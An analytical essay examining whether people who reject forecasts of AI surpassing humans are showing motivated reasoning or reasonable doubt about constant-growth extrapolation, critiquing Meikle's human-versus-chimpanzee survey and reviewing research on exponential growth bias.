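# Why people resist the conclusion that AI will surpass humans: motivated reasoning or reasonable doubt about extrapolation

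## The inference from today's level and growth rate to machines above humans

Some people say that AI systems are already capable and improving fast, but reject the implication that machines will far exceed humans within a few decades. There are three main explanations. They may misjudge compound growth and underestimate its total effect. They may dislike the idea of machines surpassing them and let that bias their reasoning. Or they may reasonably doubt that today's rate of improvement will last.

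Nathan Meikle tested for this pattern as a doctoral student in business administration at the University of Utah. In *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), he attributed it to misjudged growth and wishful thinking. He and Bonner returned to the question in a journal article, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). Whether people who reject the conclusion are mistaken depends on how good the inference is, and the inference has more parts than it first seems to.

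### The standard example

Meikle defined intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals". He asked people how intelligent computers are today compared with humans, and then how fast computers are improving. A respondent might say, for example, that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers become 50% more intelligent each year. Meikle projected these answers over 50 years.

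Growth of 50% multiplies a quantity by 1.5. Fifty years of it multiply the quantity by 1.5^50, which is about 638 million. Computers started 1,000 times behind, so dividing by 1,000 puts them about 638,000 times ahead of humans. (Meikle rounded this to 600,000.) The general formula is

R = (1 + g)^T / k

where R is the intelligence of computers divided by that of humans at the end of the period, g is the yearly growth rate as a decimal (0.5 for 50%), T is the number of years, and k is the number of times by which humans lead today. Computers are ahead whenever R is greater than 1. In the standard example R reaches 1 after about 17 years, and the other 33 years produce the enormous lead.

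The formula is much more sensitive to some answers than to others. If a respondent thought that humans lead by a factor of a million, not a thousand, computers would still be 638 times ahead after 50 years. Halving the growth rate to 25% reduces their lead more because the change compounds, leaving computers 70 times ahead instead of 638,000. Meikle also assumed that humans do not become meaningfully more intelligent in the meantime, but if they improved by 1% a year, computers would still finish about 388,000 times ahead.

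### Four premises, two of them usually unstated

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. To get from it to a claim about the future, one needs four premises:

1. The present level: humans lead computers by a factor of k today.
2. The present rate: computers now improve by g a year.
3. The constant-growth assumption: computers keep improving by the same percentage every year until the end of the period.
4. A single scale: human and computer intelligence are amounts of the same thing, and "times more intelligent" has a definite meaning.

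The implied conclusion is the result of projecting forward from a person's own estimates of AI's current level and growth rate, assuming constant growth. Respondents usually state only those two estimates, so whoever makes the projection supplies both the assumption of constant growth and the conclusion.

The assumption of constant growth comes from extrapolation, which means projecting a trend beyond the period in which it was measured. Meikle's question was "At what rate do computers become more intelligent each year?" A respondent who takes "each year" to cover the next fifty years and answers 50% is assuming constant growth. But the question is in the present tense, so it is at least as natural to answer it about the present, without making any claim about 2050. There are serious reasons to expect growth to slow, and a respondent could accept any of them and still sincerely answer "50%".

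The projection also needs a single scale on which one intelligence can be a multiple of another. Length works this way, since a ten-metre rope is twice as long as a five-metre rope in any unit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary, and psychologists do not read an IQ of 140 as twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Meikle's definition helps a little because it concerns what a system accomplishes, not how, so the objection that computers do not really understand anything does not affect the projection. But the definition has no unit, and it is hard to say what accomplishing complex goals 638,000 times better would look like. Meikle concedes that respondents may not place the two intelligences on the same "plane or even dimension".

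A related mistake is to answer the two questions on different scales. According to figures that Meikle takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and 10 million in 2002, which is growth of roughly 61% a year for 34 years. A respondent thinking of chips could reasonably say that computers improve by 50% a year. But the question about the present level concerned the ability to accomplish goals, and a computer with ten million times as many transistors isn't necessarily ten million times better at that.

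### Coherence between premises and conclusion

Few people are certain of any of these premises, which is normal in reasoning. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) notes that most everyday and scientific inference starts from beliefs held with varying confidence, and that probability theory is the standard for judging such inference. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the theory's rules.

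Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains that if a premise entails a conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premise. Every way for the premise to be true is also a way for the conclusion to be true, and the conclusion may be true in other ways too. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognizing the rule's importance. When several premises together entail a conclusion, it must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together.

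So someone who gives the four premises together a probability of 0.6 must give the conclusion at least 0.6. If they give it only 0.1, they have to revise something. They can raise the conclusion to 0.6, lower the premises to 0.1, or move both to 0.3, and logic does not determine which. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, makes this point about reasoning in general. Logic concerns what follows from what, while reasoning is revising one's beliefs, and sometimes the right revision is to give up a premise because the conclusion is absurd.

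If a puppy weighs one kilogram and gains 50% a month, the same formula gives it a weight of 638 million kilograms after 50 months. Its owner has no reason to doubt the scales or the growth chart, but should drop the assumption that the growth rate stays constant. The owner has seen adult dogs, whereas nobody has seen a fully grown AI. It is therefore much less obvious that the conclusion about AI is absurd, and people who feel strongly that it is should explain where that feeling comes from.

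The figure of 0.6 was for all the premises together. People are more likely to have a view on each one separately, and then the constraint gets weaker. Edgington uses a matchbox to show how. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 of the box's length, must overlap by at least 0.7 if both are to lie lengthwise in the box. In the same way, two premises with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 must both be true with a probability of at least 0.7. The general rule is that the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For four equally probable premises it gives these values:

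| Probability of each premise | Lowest coherent probability of the conclusion | Lowest value if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |

A person who gives each of the four premises a probability of 0.8 can therefore coherently give the conclusion as little as 0.2, and at 0.75 each the minimum falls to zero. If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, the minimum at 0.8 each is 0.41, which is still less than even odds. Small doubts add up, though an onlooker may think the person is accepting an argument and balking at its result. The values in the table are minimums because machines might surpass humans by some route that the four premises leave out, so someone who rejects constant growth can still coherently think the outcome very likely.

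The wording of the conclusion also matters. Hardly anyone who answers "50%" is confident that the rate isn't 40% or 60%, and over 50 years the difference is huge. Even an enthusiast should therefore give a low probability to the claim that computers will be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. It is much more likely that they will be more intelligent by some amount, because that claim is far weaker. Suppose someone is sure only that humans are at most 1,000 times more intelligent than computers today and that growth will never drop below 25% a year. If both can be measured on a common scale, that person is committed to computers being at least 70 times more intelligent than humans after 50 years, and can accept this while rejecting the exact figure. Anyone studying whether people resist the idea of machines above humans has to check which of the two claims people are rejecting.

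### Four responses

Someone who has given estimates of AI's current level and growth rate can respond to the conclusion they imply in one of four ways. The simplest is to accept it, raising its probability until it is consistent with the estimates.

People can also miss the conclusion by miscalculating. Someone who forgets that growth compounds, and adds 50% of the starting level every year, will calculate that computers reach 26 times their present level after 50 years, which still leaves humans about 38 times ahead. Errors in this direction are common because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a fixed percentage. People who make this error have failed to reach the implied conclusion rather than rejected it. Showing them the correct figure should help, provided they trust whoever calculated it.

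The person can also restore coherence by revising a premise. On seeing the figure of 638,000, they might say that 50% was too high, that no technology grows at one rate for half a century, or that "times more intelligent" never meant much. The last two objections do not require taking back an answer, since the person never gave one on either point. They may have had these doubts all along, so "revising" is a slightly unfair word here.

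The last response is to refuse the conclusion and revise nothing. Harman discusses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, in which the tortoise accepts the premises and agrees that the conclusion follows, but still won't draw it. Harman allows that a person who discovers an inconsistency may have neither the time nor the ability to work out which belief is wrong, and that it can then be reasonable to live with the contradiction for a while and keep it isolated. Somebody who meets a figure like 600,000 in the middle of a short survey is arguably in that position. The excuse is weaker for someone who has had time to think and still won't say which premise is wrong.

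Someone who refuses the conclusion outright and someone who revises a premise will both say that they disagree with the conclusion. An observer can tell them apart only by asking about the unstated premises.

### Bayesian updating, reasonable doubt and motivated reasoning

A person can restore coherence by revising either the premises or the conclusion, so the choice between them has to rest on something else, ideally evidence. Bayesian updating means revising the odds of a hypothesis in proportion to how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 4 that AI will keep up its growth rate for another decade, and then sees results that are three times as probable if it will as if it won't. The odds should move to 3 to 4, which raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.43. Two people who start from different odds can both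 update correctly and still disagree, so a low probability is not in itself a sign of bias.

Doubt is reasonable here when it rests on reasons the person would apply equally to a conclusion they welcomed, even if the doubt turns out to be mistaken. This is true of someone who distrusts a forecast that assumes fifty years of constant growth in computers, and would distrust the same assumption just as much in a forecast of their own pension.

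Motivated reasoning is reaching a belief partly because one wants it to be true, by searching for or weighing evidence unevenly. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from the "directional" goal of reaching a particular one. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) follows the common practice of using the term only when the directional goal dominates.

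Meikle speaks more broadly of interpreting information to suit one's "beliefs and desires". Including beliefs matters, since a person may resist the idea of superior machines because it is unpleasant or because everything they have seen so far has led them to expect humans to stay ahead, and only the first is a wish. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s raised this difficulty for the whole field, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions merely because those seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that it is also hard to call a judgment biased without some idea of what an unbiased one would be. For the state of AI in fifty years, there is no agreed answer to compare with.

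Giving a reason for a doubt doesn't settle whether the doubt is motivated. On Kunda's account, people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting beliefs, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to look for different ones. If they can't build such a case, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Someone who dislikes the thought of superior machines may therefore come to doubt that growth will stay constant, and may argue the point well, even though the same doubt would never have occurred to them about a cure for cancer. The assumption of constant growth is an obvious place to look for objections because there are real ones, and their merit doesn't depend on who raises them or why.

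## The experiment that showed people the consequences of their own answers

To test whether people apply the same doubts to welcome and unwelcome conclusions, researchers can give them two conclusions that rest on the same reasoning, only one of which they have much reason to dislike. The standard example comes from Study 4 of Meikle's dissertation, in which some participants compared computers with humans and others compared computers with chimpanzees. Meikle expected people to mind machines outdoing humans more than machines outdoing chimpanzees.

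### What participants did

Meikle recruited 802 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and paid them 10 cents each. Their average age was about 36, and 65% were women. He expected a small effect, so he aimed for about 400 people in each group, twice as many as in most of his other studies. The participants answered more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

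Participants read Meikle's definition of intelligence, then chose one of six statements comparing current levels of intelligence. In the human group, three statements put humans ahead of computers by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million, and three put computers ahead by the same factors. The chimpanzee group chose from the same list with "chimpanzees" in place of "humans". Everyone then read that computers are becoming more intelligent each year and chose a yearly rate of 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%.

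Each participant next saw what their two answers implied after 50 years. Someone who gave the answers in the standard example read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Finally, participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that this would happen.

The message mentioned the assumption that humans stay as they are, but left out the much shakier assumption that computers keep improving at the same rate. The last question was also about whether the statement was true, not whether it followed from the participant's answers. Someone could accept the arithmetic and still answer 2 because they didn't believe any technology would grow by 50% a year for half a century.

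### The conclusions on offer

The same two questions produced wildly different conclusions for different people. For participants who thought that humans lead today, the formula gives these results after 50 years:

| Yearly growth | Humans lead 100 times today | Humans lead 1,000 times today | Humans lead 1 million times today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Humans 61 times ahead | Humans 608 times ahead | Humans 608,000 times ahead |
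| 25% | Computers 701 times ahead | Computers 70 times ahead | Humans 14 times ahead |
| 50% | Computers 6.4 million times ahead | Computers 638,000 times ahead | Computers 638 times ahead |
| 100% | Computers 11 trillion times ahead | Computers 1.1 trillion times ahead | Computers 1.1 billion times ahead |
| 250% | Computers 1.6 × 10^25 times ahead | Computers 1.6 × 10^24 times ahead | Computers 1.6 × 10^21 times ahead |

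A participant in the human group who chose 1% and thought that humans lead today had no threatening conclusion to resist, because humans stayed well ahead. At 100% or 250%, the conclusion is so extreme that it is hard to know what believing it would involve. Only a few combinations of answers lead to a conclusion that a person could both picture and dislike.

The available answers also pushed people towards conclusions they might never have reached alone. Suppose someone thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 10% a year. Humans would then still be about 8.5 times ahead after 50 years. But 10% wasn't on the list, and if this person chose 25% instead, they would be told that computers would be 70 times ahead. If they disagreed with that conclusion, they would be sticking to their original opinion.

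Other answers were missing too. Participants couldn't say that humans and computers were about equal, or that humans were ten times more intelligent, because the smallest lead on offer was 100 times. They also couldn't say that computers had stopped improving or that the question made no sense. The chimpanzee group had the same restrictions, so these alone don't explain a difference between the groups. But they make it harder to treat an individual's disagreement as a refusal to follow their own beliefs through. Meikle describes it that way when he says that participants accept a rate of progress and then reject what it implies.

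### How much they agreed

People in the chimpanzee group agreed more with their conclusions than people in the human group did. Meikle had predicted that the gap would be wider among those who chose growth of 50% or more, and it was. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Participants | Human group | Chimpanzee group | Difference | Standardised difference | p |
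|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 802 | 4.29 (1.63) | 4.54 (1.56) | 0.25 | 0.16 | .024 |
| The 318 who chose 50% or more | 4.31 (1.69) | 4.89 (1.54) | 0.58 | 0.36 | .002 |

The p-value of .024 means that if the choice of species made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 24 times in 1,000. The standardised difference, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of answers, gives a better idea of the effect's size. A value of 0.16 means that a random member of the chimpanzee group would agree more than a random member of the human group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 0.36, the figure is 60%. Both percentages assume the ratings follow a bell curve. The effect is therefore small overall and modest among people who chose high growth.

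The estimate of the overall gap is also imprecise. Meikle doesn't report the size of each group, but if the groups were roughly equal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.47 points, and a gap at the low end would be too small to matter.

Meikle gives no separate averages for the 484 people who chose 1% or 25%, but one can work them out from the other averages. Assuming even splits between the human and chimpanzee groups, they come to about 4.28 and 4.31 respectively, almost no gap, and moderately uneven splits barely change this. Nearly all of the overall difference therefore comes from the 40% of participants who chose high growth. Their gap exceeds everyone else's by about 2.4 standard errors, so chance doesn't explain the contrast very well.

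In the human group, people who chose high growth agreed with their conclusions about as much as people who chose low growth (4.31 and 4.28). In the chimpanzee group, people who chose high growth agreed considerably more than those who chose low growth (4.89 and 4.31). The gap between the groups at high growth therefore came from higher agreement about chimpanzees. If an unwelcome conclusion puts people off, one might instead have expected agreement in the human group to fall once the growth rate was high enough to put machines far ahead.

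That doesn't refute the motivational explanation. People who choose 100% are probably more enthusiastic about computers than people who choose 1%, and might agree more with any bold statement about computers. In the human group, dislike of the conclusion could have cancelled out that enthusiasm. But the two effects would have to be about the same size, and the study can't measure either one separately.

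### Lukewarm agreement and outright rejection

Every average in the table is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even the average participant in the human group leaned slightly towards accepting the implications. Meikle concluded that participants accept the premises "but then reject the implications", but his results show only weaker agreement about humans than about chimpanzees.

Even with an average near the middle, many participants may have disagreed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten of the high-growth participants in the human group answered 3 or lower. These participants best fit the puzzle, since they said that computers were improving very fast and then disagreed with the result. The same calculation gives nearly two in ten for the chimpanzee group. On these rough figures, more than half of the disagreement in the human group would have occurred even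 if the conclusion had been about chimpanzees. So even if motivated reasoning explains the whole gap between the groups, it explains less than half of the disagreement in the human group.

Study 4 also can't distinguish people who rejected the exact multiple from people who rejected the idea that computers would be more intelligent at all, because participants rated only the multiple. Someone certain that machines would be 50 times more intelligent should have disagreed with the figure of 600,000, and Study 4 would have counted that as resistance. An answer of 4 could mean that the person thought the claim was as likely as not, or that they didn't understand it.

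Carelessness probably pulled the averages towards the middle as well. Meikle notes elsewhere in the dissertation that people on Mechanical Turk routinely fail his comprehension questions. The survey paid only 10 cents, so some people will have answered without reading carefully. Random answers would also shrink the gap between the groups, so the effect among people who were paying attention could be larger than the one he measured.

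### What the comparison with chimpanzees rules out

Meikle interprets the gap as motivated reasoning. He argues that humans want to be competent and powerful, so they are reluctant to agree that computers will surpass them. The chimpanzee group gives this argument some support, because it makes several other explanations unlikely.

Errors in compounding are the clearest case. Meikle found in a separate study that people greatly underestimate exponential growth when they rely on intuition, but in Study 4 both groups saw the result already worked out. Participants might still have found it surprising, but that should have been true in both groups. A dislike of enormous numbers, a tendency to agree with survey statements, and a felt need to be consistent with earlier answers should also have affected both groups alike, because none of them depends on which species the computers are competing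 against.

If participants had been judging only whether the conclusion followed from their answers, the two groups should have agreed equally. They didn't, so at least some people were responding to what the conclusion was about.

The size of the numbers may even have made the result Meikle predicted less likely. People presumably think computers compare better with chimpanzees than with humans, so their answers would have implied larger leads over chimpanzees. Someone who thought computers were already 100 times more intelligent than chimpanzees and chose 50% would have read that computers would be 64 billion times more intelligent than chimpanzees in 50 years. If bigger multiples are harder to believe, the chimpanzee group should have agreed less.

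At high growth rates the two groups were considering much the same future, which also supports Meikle. A participant who put chimpanzees 100 times ahead of computers and chose 50% would have read that computers were going to be about 6.4 million times more intelligent than chimpanzees. Unless humans are more than 6.4 million times as intelligent as chimpanzees, those computers have overtaken humans too, though the statement doesn't mention it. A person who took the figures at face value would have little reason to accept that future when computers were compared with chimpanzees and resist it when they were compared with humans, unless the mention of humans itself caused the resistance.

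### Why the gap may not be motivated reasoning

Most people probably did not take the figures literally. Almost nobody has good grounds for believing in a lead of 6.4 million times rather than 2 million or 20 million, so participants who agreed must have been agreeing with a looser idea, such as that computers will be far ahead. That idea is easier to believe about chimpanzees.

Doubt about constant growth can produce the gap without wishful thinking. Someone might think that computers will improve by 50% a year for 15 years and then stop, which would make them about 438 times as intelligent as they are now. If chimpanzees are 100 times as intelligent as computers today and humans are 1,000 times as intelligent, computers will end up 4.4 times as intelligent as chimpanzees, but humans will still be 2.3 times as intelligent as computers. This person should think that both of the survey's 50-year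 figures are far too high, but that computers will at least surpass chimpanzees. They could reasonably give the statement about chimpanzees a 4 and the one about humans a 2 while applying the same doubt to both.

Humans are both our own species and the most intelligent species we know of. By replacing them with chimpanzees, Study 4 removed a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it also lowered the standard that computers have to reach. Either change could reduce disagreement.

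The groups also may not have rated comparable statements. Even in 2018, a participant could easily have thought that computers were already better than chimpanzees at accomplishing complex goals. That person had to accept that computers would extend their lead, while someone in the human group who put humans ahead had to accept that computers would overtake humans. Meikle doesn't report how many people in each group chose each level, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from this. Comparing only people who had given the same pair of answers would have removed the difference in wording, though it wouldn't have made humans as easy to surpass as chimpanzees.

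The larger gap, among people who chose high growth, is also weaker evidence because participants chose a growth rate after learning which species they were comparing with computers. If thinking about humans made some of them choose a lower rate, the people who chose high growth in the human group differed from those in the chimpanzee group, and the 0.58 points may partly reflect that difference. If Meikle assigned people to the two groups at random, the full groups should have been alike at the start, and the small overall gap is a fair estimate of the effect of changing the species.

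This could also have concealed motivated reasoning. A participant who disliked the idea of machines catching up with humans might have chosen 1% for that reason, and then agreed that humans would stay ahead. Meikle would have counted them as accepting their conclusion. Comparing the growth rates chosen in the two groups would help reveal this, because everyone answered the same question about growth, and any difference would have to come from the species they had just been thinking about.

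The lack of a common scale, which Meikle acknowledges, is a problem for the chimpanzee group as well. It would cancel out if it affected both groups equally, but it may well affect them differently. People might think of a chimpanzee's intelligence as solving simple problems, which computers can do, but associate human intelligence with judgment, humour and knowing what to say to a grieving friend. "600,000 times more intelligent than humans" would then make less sense to them than the same claim about chimpanzees, and they would agree with it less because it confused them.

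Finally, Meikle did not ask participants in Study 4 how unpleasant they found the conclusion. He writes that it is "presumably" more aversive for computers to surpass humans than to surpass chimpanzees, but he did not measure how participants felt about either. Earlier in the dissertation, he says he expects people to resist the idea of human inferiority when it is tied to something they dislike, such as a loss of autonomy. The statements in Study 4 mentioned only intelligence, so participants had to imagine the consequences. His later studies attached good and bad consequences to technological progress, so they test the role of wishes more directly.

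### The 2024 article

Meikle and Bonner published their article in the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. It reports two experiments with several hundred participants in the United States, according to *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, an April 2024 news item from the University of Kansas, whose business school Meikle had by then joined.

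According to the University of Kansas news item, the article found that people underestimate what AI can do because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding closely fits the design of Study 4, and one of the article's experiments may be a version of that study. But the news item gives no averages or effect sizes, and it mentions chimpanzees only in Meikle's remark that a little extra intelligence put humans above them in the food chain. The figures of 4.29 and 4.54 therefore belong to the dissertation, and quoting them as results of the peer-reviewed article would be a mistake.

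The sample question in the news item differs from anything in Study 4. Participants imagined a future 20 years away in which AIs are as intelligent as humans, and rated how positive they felt about it. This is clearly better in two ways. Equality is much easier to picture than a 600,000-fold lead, and the question measures how people feel about the prospect instead of presuming that they dislike it. On its own, though, it shows only whether people like the idea. Connecting their feelings with motivated reasoning would also require knowing how likely they thought that future was, and ruling out that both answers came from something else, such as how much they knew about AI.

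Meikle's interpretation had not changed much. He told the University of Kansas that people expect AI not to overtake them because they don't want it to, though he also said, more cautiously, that they may have their heads in the sand. He compared it to someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer who feels healthy, doesn't want cancer, and so puts the risk at 20%. The AI case is weaker because doctors can count how many people get cancer, which shows that 20% is too low, but nobody has a corresponding figure for machines overtaking humans. Study 4 used chimpanzees as a substitute for that reason, though the two cases also differ in plausibility.

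He also said that he doesn't mind that a calculator can calculate better than he can, and that he would object only if it were collecting his paycheck. If other people feel the same way, the bare statement that computers will be more intelligent may not threaten them much, and Study 4 was a weak test of motivated reasoning. We would then expect a small gap, but we would also expect one if the chimpanzee statements were merely a bit more plausible.

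The news item also accidentally demonstrates how badly people grasp exponential growth intuitively. According to the item, Meikle said that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The actual amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

No one seems to have independently replicated Study 4, unless one counts whatever part of it the 2024 experiments repeat. A rerun would be cheap but would need more participants. If the true standardised difference is 0.16, another study with 802 participants would have only about a 60% chance of producing a p-value below .05. A 90% chance would require roughly 1,700 participants. Even a successful rerun would not explain why people agree more about chimpanzees.

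## Misjudging compound growth

The survey in Study 4 gave participants the result of fifty years of growth, so they didn't have to calculate it. When people estimate compound growth themselves, most guess far too low, even when a higher figure would be good news. A 2009 blog post on the economics site Econlib quotes a study in which people estimated the total effect of steady economic growth. The correct answer was 238.64%, the total growth from 5% a year over 25 years. About nine in ten participants guessed lower, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and double the true value.

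The blogger took this as evidence that the public is too gloomy about the economy. But people also underestimate how much savings will grow at a fixed rate of interest, where there is little to be gloomy about. If people guessed what they hoped was true, they would overestimate their savings. Exponential growth bias therefore looks like a calculation error, and someone could make it about AI without caring whether machines overtake humans.

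### How researchers measure the bias

According to *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016), Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on misjudging exponential growth in 1975. They asked people to continue rising series of numbers, such as an index of pollution, and 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people continuing such series did multiply by a constant factor at each step, as they should, but that the factor was much too small. They typically behaved as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size, and showing them more of the series didn't help.

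People seem to have trouble with compounding rather than with forecasting in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, brought the subject into economics. They define the bias as a tendency to treat exponential growth as if it were a straight line, and they found that more biased households borrow more and save less. Almenberg and Gerdes (2011), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, follow their definition and express the bias with a single number, θ:

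perceived final value = starting value × (1 + g)^((1 − θ)T)

Here g is the growth rate and T is the number of years. If θ is 0, the person compounds correctly. If θ is 0.5, they treat 50 years of growth as 25, and if θ is 1, they see no growth.

Almenberg and Gerdes used a survey in which about 1,300 Swedish adults were asked what 100 kronor would grow to after 30 years at 7% a year. Roughly half answered. The correct amount is 761 kronor, and their median guess was 410, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.3. But 38% of them guessed too high, so the tendency to underestimate has many exceptions at a low growth rate.

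Levy and Tasoff object that the 1975 model has people underestimating growth even after one period, when there is nothing to compound yet. Three-quarters of their own participants got that case exactly right. The formula with θ has the same flaw. They propose instead that people let part of the growth compound and add the rest as a fixed amount each year:

perceived multiple = (1 + ag)^T + (1 − a)gT

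Levy and Tasoff measured how accurately a representative sample of Americans accounted for compound growth, on a scale from 0 (ignoring compounding) to 1 (compounding correctly). The median estimate was 0.6, and about a third of people were at 0. Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accuracy and let them use calculators or ask friends, yet 96% still showed some bias. More educated people did no better.

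Many people misjudge compound growth even over two years. In *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable*, Stango and Zinman asked Americans what $200 would grow to after two years at 10% annual interest. Among those who gave usable answers, 44% correctly said $242, while 29% said $240, which leaves out the interest on the first year's interest.

### How much bias it takes to hide the overtaking

Applied to the standard example (a 1,000-fold human lead and growth of 50% a year), the two formulas show what people with different degrees of bias would expect:

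| How the person compounds | Perceived growth of computers | Perceived result after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 638 million times | Computers 638,000 times ahead |
| Like Levy and Tasoff's median participant (a = 0.6) | 498,000 times | Computers 498 times ahead |
| Like the average Swede who underestimated (θ = 0.443) | 80,000 times | Computers 80 times ahead |
| Halves the exponent (θ = 0.5) | 25,000 times | Computers 25 times ahead |
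| Uses a fifth of the exponent (θ = 0.8) | 58 times | Humans 17 times ahead |
| Adds 50% of the starting level each year (a = 0) | 26 times | Humans 38 times ahead |

Somebody who halves the exponent is wrong by a factor of about 25,000 but still concludes that computers will be far ahead. A person has to ignore about two-thirds of the exponent to conclude that computers won't overtake humans. The typical errors in the Swedish and American surveys are much smaller, although the third of Americans who ignored compounding would reach that conclusion.

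This assumes that people's θ stays the same from one problem to another, which is probably wrong. The Swedish question concerned growth of 7% a year, and the errors are much larger at 50%.

### Meikle's savings questions

For Study 3 of his dissertation, Meikle recruited 455 Americans and asked each of them about one of six growth rates, from 10% to 500%. Participants imagined depositing $1 in a bank at that rate. They saw the balance for the first three years, then guessed it after 20 and 40 years. Meikle told them not to use a calculator or scratch paper, because he wanted their intuition. These are the results for the four lower rates:

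| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct balance after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |

At 250% and 500%, between 94.5% and 98.6% guessed too low.

Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster and the period gets longer. But he measured accuracy as the gap in dollars between the guess and the right answer, which makes that result almost inevitable. At 50% growth, a person who always guesses half the correct amount is off by about $1,700 after 20 years and $5.5 million after 40, though their judgment is equally good both times. The share of people who guessed too low is better evidence, and it does rise steeply between 10% and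 50% growth.

The 50% group is the most useful here because its growth rate matches the standard example's. Nearly everyone in it guessed too low, so Meikle's median errors also give the median guesses, which were about $40 after 20 years and $135 after 40. Ignoring compounding would have given $11 and $21, so the typical participant knew that growth compounds but had little idea how much. In the formula, θ was about 0.55 over 20 years and 0.7 over 40, both more than twice the value for the median Swedish guess.

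Someone who applied the 40-year guess to computers would expect them to become 135 times as intelligent as they are now, which would leave humans about seven times ahead. By the correct calculation, computers would be 11,000 times ahead by then. Only a strong bias would make someone miss that computers would overtake humans, but bias that strong was typical in Study 3.

Calculators would presumably have helped, but perhaps less than expected, since Levy and Tasoff's participants did so badly with every tool available. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a later laboratory experiment in which people overrated both their own answers to questions about compound growth and their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. This overconfidence matters because people who feel sure that 50 years of growth can't amount to much have no reason to check.

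The savings questions also avoid a problem with the older experiments. Someone who gives a low forecast for a pollution index may have compounded badly, or may expect governments to step in before the air becomes unbreathable. A researcher can count the low forecast as an error only by assuming constant growth. Meikle's imaginary bank guaranteed its rate, so participants had no such reason to give a low answer.

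But AI progress has no guaranteed growth rate, and people may not form their expectations of it by compounding one. In another of Meikle's studies, laypeople's median predicted dates for human-level AI were no later than experts', which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exponential growth bias makes the public badly underestimate AI.

### Attempts to correct the error

People's estimates of exponential growth depend heavily on how the growth is described. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which people estimated the spread of a disease over 30 days, starting from 974 cases. The correct answer was about a million under both descriptions they were given. When people read that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% were biased and the median guess was 15,000. When they read that cases doubled every three days, 67% were biased and the median guess was 256,000. Growth of 50%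 a year is the same as doubling about every 20 months, and people might find the standard example less surprising if they heard it described that way.

Describing a decline also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when the series went down rather than up. The standard example could instead describe the human lead shrinking from 1,000 times to 667 after a year, then 444, and so on until it disappears. Other methods have failed, including a graph that Levy and Tasoff showed their participants.

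Correcting the error can also change what people think should be done. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when infections were multiplying quickly. The researchers first asked people to guess the number of cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the early days and too low for the last two.

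In their second study, Lammers and colleagues warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine linear growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants described the growth more accurately than a control group and were more supportive of social distancing (p = .019). The control group wasn't told the doubling time, so the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the warning about the mistake.

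The third study fixed this by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. The only difference was that one group got help with compounding, by first making four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = .024). Nobody wanted more infections or a lockdown, yet people moved towards both conclusions once they had worked through the steps. This is good evidence that miscalculation alone can keep people from an unwelcome conclusion.

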